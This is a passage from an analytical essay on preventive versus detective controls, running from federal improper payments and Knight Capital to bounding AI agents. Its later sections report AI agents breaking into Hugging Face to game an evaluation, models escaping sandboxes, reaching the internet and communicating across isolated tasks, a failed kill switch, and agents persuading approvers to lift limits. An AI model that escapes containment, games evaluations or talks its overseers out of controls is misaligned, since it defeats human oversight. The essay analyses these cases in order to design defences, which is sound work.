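GAO reaches the opposite conclusion from our cost comparison. In paragraph 10.12 of the Green Book, it tells federal managers to consider preventive controls first, because they "generally offer the most cost-efficient use of resources" and usually work well against fraud and improper payments. Managers should then consider detective controls, and may use both for the same risk. GAO expects few cases where a preventive control would work better but managers can't put it in place. In those cases, it tells them to make detection stronger and faster.

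The disagreement is mostly about how well organizations can recover improper payments. Our company recovered 80% of the improperly paid money it found, while the federal government has a much worse record of recovery.

Federal agencies estimated that they made about $186 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Improper Payments*. An improper payment is one that an agency shouldn't have made or made in the wrong amount. The estimates cover 64 programs. Those programs spent about $4.5 trillion, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025*, so about 4% of their spending was improper. About $153 billion of the total was overpayments, and the rest included underpayments and payments with too little documentation to judge.

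Much of the improper payment total isn't fraud. CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, says some payments count as improper only because a state or contractor missed an administrative step. But estimates of improper payments may also miss a lot of fraud. The Congressional Research Service cites a separate GAO estimate that the government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud.

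Agencies overpaid $175 billion in fiscal 2023 and recovered $26 billion that year. The official recovery rate was 76%, but only of the $34 billion that agencies had identified for recovery. The Congressional Research Service puts the rate at 15% of all overpayments. OpenTheBooks' *Improper Payments Down from Covid-Era Highs But “Confirmed Fraud” Info Missing* reported almost $24 billion of recoveries for the latest fiscal year, or about 16% of the $153 billion overpaid. The 15% and 16% figures are approximate because some of the money recovered in a year comes from earlier overpayments.

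GAO's advice also makes sense for our company if the recovery rate is 15%. Checking afterwards would then recover $15,000 of its $100,000 in bad payments, for a net gain of $5,000, compared with $10,000 for checking first.

Recovery depends heavily on who received the money. The Department of Energy recovered about 99% of the $227 million in overpayments it identified, according to the *Department of Energy* page on the federal payment accuracy website. An agency can deduct an overpayment from a regular contractor's next bill, but it can't do that with a fraudster who has disappeared. The agency may also decide not to pursue people who were overpaid through no fault of their own and can't afford to repay.

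Governments sometimes pay applicants before verifying their eligibility, and can lose money as a result. During the pandemic, several agencies let applicants certify their own eligibility so that money would quickly reach the people and businesses that needed it. Fraud in pandemic programs probably exceeded $300 billion. By May 2023, the Department of Labor had recovered only 12% of the $55.8 billion in unemployment benefits overpaid in the previous three years.

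One program reimbursed health care providers for treating uninsured patients. A contractor was supposed to confirm that each patient had no insurance, but it checked only if the provider supplied a Social Security number and otherwise paid the claim automatically. Auditors found that 92% of the claims paid in fiscal 2022 went through without the check. As with Citigroup's missing price data, the control should have blocked the transaction, or at least held it, when the information was missing.

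The government has since put more effort into checks before payment. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Management*, a March 2025 executive order made it easier for agencies to share data through Do Not Pay, a system that screens recipients before they are paid. A law signed in February 2026 gives the system permanent access to Social Security's full death records. There is some evidence that earlier checks help. Estimated improper payments in traditional Medicare fell by $2.9 billion in fiscal 2025, which the health department attributed to better controls, including approval of some services before patients receive them. GAO cautions that sampling variation could explain part of such declines.

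### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Checking afterwards works badly when losses grow faster than people can respond. On August 1, 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how it happened.

Knight was updating the software that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on this function, so orders with that signal made the server run the old code. Knight had also moved the code that stopped the old function when an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders.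 It made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

Knight had several chances to detect the problem. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automated control stopped trading when the account exceeded that limit. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

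One attempt to fix the problem made it worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began running the old function as well.

Better monitoring would have reduced the loss. But the loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so even a team that had stopped the software within five minutes might have lost $50 million.

The SEC had already anticipated this kind of failure in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Its example was a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Some brokers were letting customers trade directly on exchanges without any prior checks, which could make trading faster.

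The resulting market access rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits, or appearing to be mistakes, before they reach the market. The broker must generally control these checks itself rather than rely on a customer's assurance. The rule also includes detection, since surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. Brokers must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them.

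Knight, the first firm charged under the rule, agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). Most of its preventive controls checked orders before the orders reached the faulty software. The SEC said Knight also needed controls at the last point before the market, such as one that compared the orders entering the software with those leaving it. This is another reason for our company to put the agent's payment cap at the bank, the last point before the money leaves.

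Requiring a preventive control doesn't ensure that it works well. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the organization that oversees US brokers, lists continuing problems such as unreasonable capital thresholds, price checks that exclude some types of order, and firms using outside vendors' controls without understanding how they work.

### How agents change the comparison

Giving the work to an agent changes several terms in the cost comparison. The table starts with our company's original figures and changes one assumption at a time, then all three together.

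| Assumption | Net gain from checking first | Net gain from checking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $10,000 | $62,000 |
| Software cuts the cost of a prior check from $8 to $2 | $70,000 | $62,000 |
| Faster payments cut recovery from 80% to 40% | $10,000 | $26,000 |
| Lost deterrence leads to ten more bad payments | $28,000 | $76,400 |
| All three changes | $88,000 | $33,200 |

Cheaper prior checks make the largest difference. GAO notes that automated controls are usually more efficient and reliable than manual ones. Software can also make later checks cheaper, but these cost only $10,000 to begin with, so there is less to save. The table assumes the cheaper prior check still stops 90% of bad payments. If it stopped only 80%, the gain in the second row would fall to $60,000, and checking afterwards would still be slightly better.

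An organization can recover less money when its agent works quickly, because the agent can make more payments before anyone notices a fault, and recipients have longer to spend the money. Our agent normally handles about 60 invoices an hour, so a person still has time to intervene. An agent trading shares or deleting files could do most of its damage before a person reads the first alert.

Weaker deterrence matters less in this example. The example adds only ten bad payments for it, because most bad payments are mistakes, which deterrence does little to prevent. Both gains in that row rise because there are more bad payments to catch, but the gap between them narrows by only $3,600.

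The original reasons for avoiding blocks still apply when the software is cheap. It can hold good payments by mistake, and it can't inspect cartons that haven't arrived.

### Dividing the work between blocking and monitoring

A company can treat some payments differently from others. Suppose 500 of our company's monthly payments go to new suppliers. These include ten of the 50 bad payments, and the company can recover only 20% of the money in the bad payments it finds there. The other 9,500 payments go to established suppliers, where it can recover 95%. The average recovery rate is still 80%.

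The company gains by using prior checks where an error would be hard to reverse. At the original costs of $8 for a prior check and $1 for a later one, checking the new suppliers first yields a net gain of $14,000, compared with $3,100 for checking them afterwards. Checking the established suppliers afterwards yields $58,900. The combination is worth $72,900 a month, compared with $62,000 for checking everything afterwards and $10,000 for checking everything first.

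Current designs for agents follow a similar pattern. Anthropic's auto mode checks only riskier actions before they run, COSO's reconciliation agent sends only doubtful matches to people, and the guidance that CISA announced reserves human approval for high-impact actions. In all three, people review only a minority of actions in advance, which also reduces approval fatigue. These are product designs and official advice, so they don't show how most companies divide the work in practice.

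Companies can also have monitoring trigger a block automatically, which Knight failed to do. For example, software could suspend our agent's login if the agent made more than 200 payments in an hour, over three times its normal rate. No employee would have to read an alert first, and an employee could restore the login if the agent was only clearing a backlog. The suspension would stop only later payments, so the first 200, at $5,000 each, could still cost the company $1 million.

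## Whether organizational controls can bound highly capable AI

Suspending an AI agent's login stops the agent no matter how capable it is, provided it can't undo the suspension itself or persuade someone to restore its access. Researchers disagree about how far companies can rely on such controls once agents become more capable than their human supervisors.

### The argument that permissions limit power

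The best-known optimistic argument comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It distinguishes capability, which is roughly how well a system can perform tasks, from power, which is the ability to modify one's environment. A system can therefore become more capable without becoming more powerful. For example, if a bank refuses any payment above $5,000 from a company's invoice agent, replacing the agent with a model that can prove new theorems would not raise that limit.

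The argument has five premises:

1. Capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but it doesn't turn into power by itself. An AI system also needs access to tools, money or records, and people decide whether to grant it.
2. Organizations grant access gradually. A system has to prove reliable where little is at stake before anyone trusts it with important decisions. If a robot sent to buy paperclips ignored traffic laws to get there faster, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.
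3. People already know many ways to limit access and contain mistakes. The essay's examples include least privilege, reversible actions and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. It also counts financial controls among the layers of protection against catastrophe.
4. AI systems won't be much more capable than people who have AI to help them, so agents won't outmatch the people in charge.
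5. Organizations will want to use these controls, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Regulation can strengthen that incentive.

If all five are true, people can limit an AI system without first solving alignment, the problem of making its goals match what its developer or user intended. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard." Many of the limits are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

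They expect little from having a person approve every action, because they think this usually turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe competitor. The concern about rubber-stamping fits the evidence on approval fatigue.

The same permission can let a more capable agent do more. Our agent is allowed to message the accounts payable manager to ask for approval. If a new model argues better than the old one, it will get more approvals with the same permissions. A company therefore needs to review an agent's permissions when it changes the model, even if the agent's job stays the same.

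A permission can also become more dangerous during a task. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, the engineer Daniel Alabi says OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Alabi recommends reassessing an agent's tools, and whether the agent should continue, each time it gains a new capability.

### Management override

In a note to paragraph A5 of AS 2201, the PCAOB lists lapses in judgment, breakdowns from human failures, collusion, and improper management override as inherent limitations of internal control. Earlier cases, such as the mistake by Citibank's three approvers, illustrate the first two. Two AI agents running on the same model can take the place of two colluding people.

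Management override happens when someone with authority over a control sets it aside. In a typical accounting fraud, a chief financial officer tells a clerk to post a false entry, and the clerk obeys. With an AI agent, override can look much more innocent, because the people who benefit from the agent's speed may also be able to widen its permissions.

Suppose the head of our accounts department earns a bonus for paying invoices quickly. Every payment above $5,000 waits for a manager, so the department head raises the agent's limit by 25% each quarter. After ten increases, the limit is

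*$5,000 × 1.25^10 ≈ $46,600*

No single increase in the limit looks reckless, and each quarter without a disaster seems to justify the next increase, even though a few such quarters are weak evidence about rare losses. The department benefits immediately, while the whole company bears any loss. Having the bank enforce the limit mechanically doesn't help, because the department head sets it.

Narayanan and Kapoor called letting AI do larger tasks from start to finish "an ever-present temptation," but expected the resulting risks to discourage organizations from giving up too much control. That is plausible when errors are frequent, easy to see and harmful to the company that makes them, but less so for rare disasters or for harm to outsiders, such as the suppliers whose bank details an agent might leak.

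The incidents of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise their view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they say they were "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions. In their account, known methods of control would have prevented hundreds of OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face to learn how an evaluation was grading them. They now say that controlling agents is not a solved problem, and that controls will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in those controls. They want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

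This is a substantial concession about companies' incentives. The incident looks more like neglect than override, since nobody in this account deliberately set aside a working control. But failing to install a control leaves a company at least as exposed as having a manager switch it off.

Auditors have some experience with managers overriding controls. Paragraph .14 of the PCAOB's AS 2201 lists types of control that might address this, and most have a rough equivalent for AI agents.

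| What the auditor's list covers | Possible equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Unusual transactions and late journal entries | Permission changes just before a deadline or outside the normal process |
| Transactions with related parties | Requests for wider permissions from the team that benefits |
| Significant estimates by management | A manager's estimate of the agent's error rate that supports a higher limit |
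| Incentives and pressures to falsify results | Bonuses that reward speed and ignore losses |

The PCAOB adds that a smaller company might rely on closer oversight by its audit committee. Our company could send that committee a list of every change to the agent's permissions, and require someone whose pay doesn't depend on the agent's output to approve any increase.

Charnock and colleagues propose a similar outside check on AI developers. Independent evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's, publish a report at least quarterly, and take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. There is some evidence that this can work. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about.

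The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators. The commitments are voluntary, so managers could still remove this safeguard against override by ending the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues want the most serious concerns to eventually reach a government body if other mechanisms fail.

### Persuading the person who approves

An agent that can't get past a block might persuade someone to lift it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They wrote that AI would be much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded.

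*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested AI against people with strong incentives to win. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of the experiments, the persuader tried to change the participant's view of a UK policy, and the researchers measured the change on a 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead over them |
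|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 points |

Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed but didn't close the gap. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. After talking to the AI, they gave an average of 14.7 pence more than after talking to professional fundraisers.

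The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false.

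These results don't directly refute the prediction, because the participants had little to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that people giving up a £20 bonus to charity is weak evidence of whether AI could persuade them to do something dangerous. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points when the researchers asked again, typically ten months later.

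Neither point is very reassuring about approvals. A persuasive message's effect only has to last until the manager clicks "approve." A manager who approves a bad payment is also spending the company's money, so self-interest protects less than it would if the money were their own. On the other hand, a manager can look up the order and is responsible for the result, while the participants were volunteers talking to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI could sway the people who audit it, but didn't test this.

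Our company could limit the agent's requests to 50 words, but that might not be enough, since the AI with short, slow replies still did as well as the coached champions. It would be safer to leave the agent's arguments out of the request. Ordinary software could fill in a form with the supplier, amount and order number from the company's own records, and the manager could decide from that.

The company should also keep the agent from messaging anyone who can change its limits. Otherwise, the agent might persuade the chief financial officer, who sets the bank's daily cap, to raise it.

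### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

On September 20, 2026, one of OpenAI's internal research models escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company had already announced a pause in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox.

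In October, OpenAI said it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline training environment and tests in which the company's strongest models attacked its boundaries. The models found new ways to reach the internet and to communicate between tasks meant to be isolated. That is worrying, but it is better for a company to learn this from its own tests than from an incident.

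OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the company's controls from research to public release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Monitoring can also stop a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so

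*actions before the halt = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to decide + 35)*

Our invoice agent handles about one invoice a minute, so it would process at most one more after the halt order. A thousand agents that each took one action per second could take 35,000 more actions. If people needed an hour to notice the problem, the agents would already have taken 3.6 million actions, and those taken during the halt would be only about 1% of the total. For fast systems, automatic detection therefore helps more than a quicker halt. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so even an immediate halt order would have come too late.

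This case supports both sides of the debate. OpenAI, a leading developer, failed to contain its own models twice in one summer, and its emergency stop didn't work when it was needed. But it also interrupted some of its most valuable work for 11 days, which is evidence against the idea that managers will always put speed first. Cutting the connection also didn't require knowing the model's goals.

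The case is also harder than most in that, as OpenAI points out, models in development may not have completed their safety training, unlike the models it releases to customers.

An offline environment is a strong control because it leaves fewer openings to guard than a restricted connection. But our company can't use it for the invoice agent, which has to connect to the bank. Developers can isolate a model while they train it, but much of its value to customers comes from its access to the customers' own systems.

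### Whether blocks hold as capability grows

Critics argue that organizations developed internal controls for actors who work at human speed, have human skills and have something to lose. An AI agent may differ in all three respects. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes 2025 exercises that simulated a loss of control at an AI developer and showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

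Defenders reply that a mechanical block doesn't depend on speed, fear or motive. But as the sandbox escapes showed, real blocks have flaws, and a more capable agent is more likely to find them. Suppose that on each invoice our agent has a chance *q* of coming across a way around a block, whether or not it is looking for one. Over *n* invoices,

*chance of finding at least one way around = 1 − (1 − q)^n*

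If *q* is one in 100,000, the chance is about 10% in a month of 10,000 invoices and 70% in a year. If a better model raises *q* to one in 10,000, the chance is 63% in the first month, even with the same block and an agent that is no less honest. The calculation treats each invoice as an independent attempt, so it understates the risk if the agent can remember what it tried before.

An agent that finds a way around a block may not use it, and the company can also reduce *q* by finding and fixing flaws first. Defenders expect AI to help with this. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a defender can examine the inside of an AI system and put several layers of protection around it. In one practical case, Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defenses to detect the intruding agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

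AI isn't always a dependable investigator, though. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the same incident at OpenAI, they had so much to analyze that they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Kapoor and Narayanan also take some comfort from the recent incidents, because the agents were bad at hiding their actions and the public learned of them while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. This gives companies time to improve their controls, but the evidence is limited because it would not include an agent that hid its actions well.

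Some threats are outside the reach of a company's permissions. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the journalist Derek Thompson's argument that AI is unusually dangerous because even its developers don't know what risks will emerge. They disagree with Thompson about the remedy, but acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organizations adopt technology. Our company can cancel its own agent's login, but if a thief's agent sends forged emails to its staff, the company can only make its staff and systems harder to fool.

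In *Control Inversion*, Anthony Aguirre makes the more fundamental objection that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it gives its users less power and takes more for itself. Controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, through formally verified systems (ones whose behavior can be proved mathematically) and very gradual increases in capability. But Aguirre thinks this would require developers to reverse nearly all their current priorities and practices.

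Aguirre is concerned about superintelligence, but a milder version of the problem could affect our company even if the agent never misbehaves. After a few years, the clerks who used to process invoices may have left, and nobody else may know how to handle unusual ones. The chief financial officer could still cancel the agent's login in a few seconds, but 10,000 invoices a month would then go unpaid. A permission that the company can't withdraw without disrupting payments is a much weaker limit than it appears on paper. The company could find out how dependent it has become by switching the agent off for a day each quarter and checking whether suppliers still get paid.
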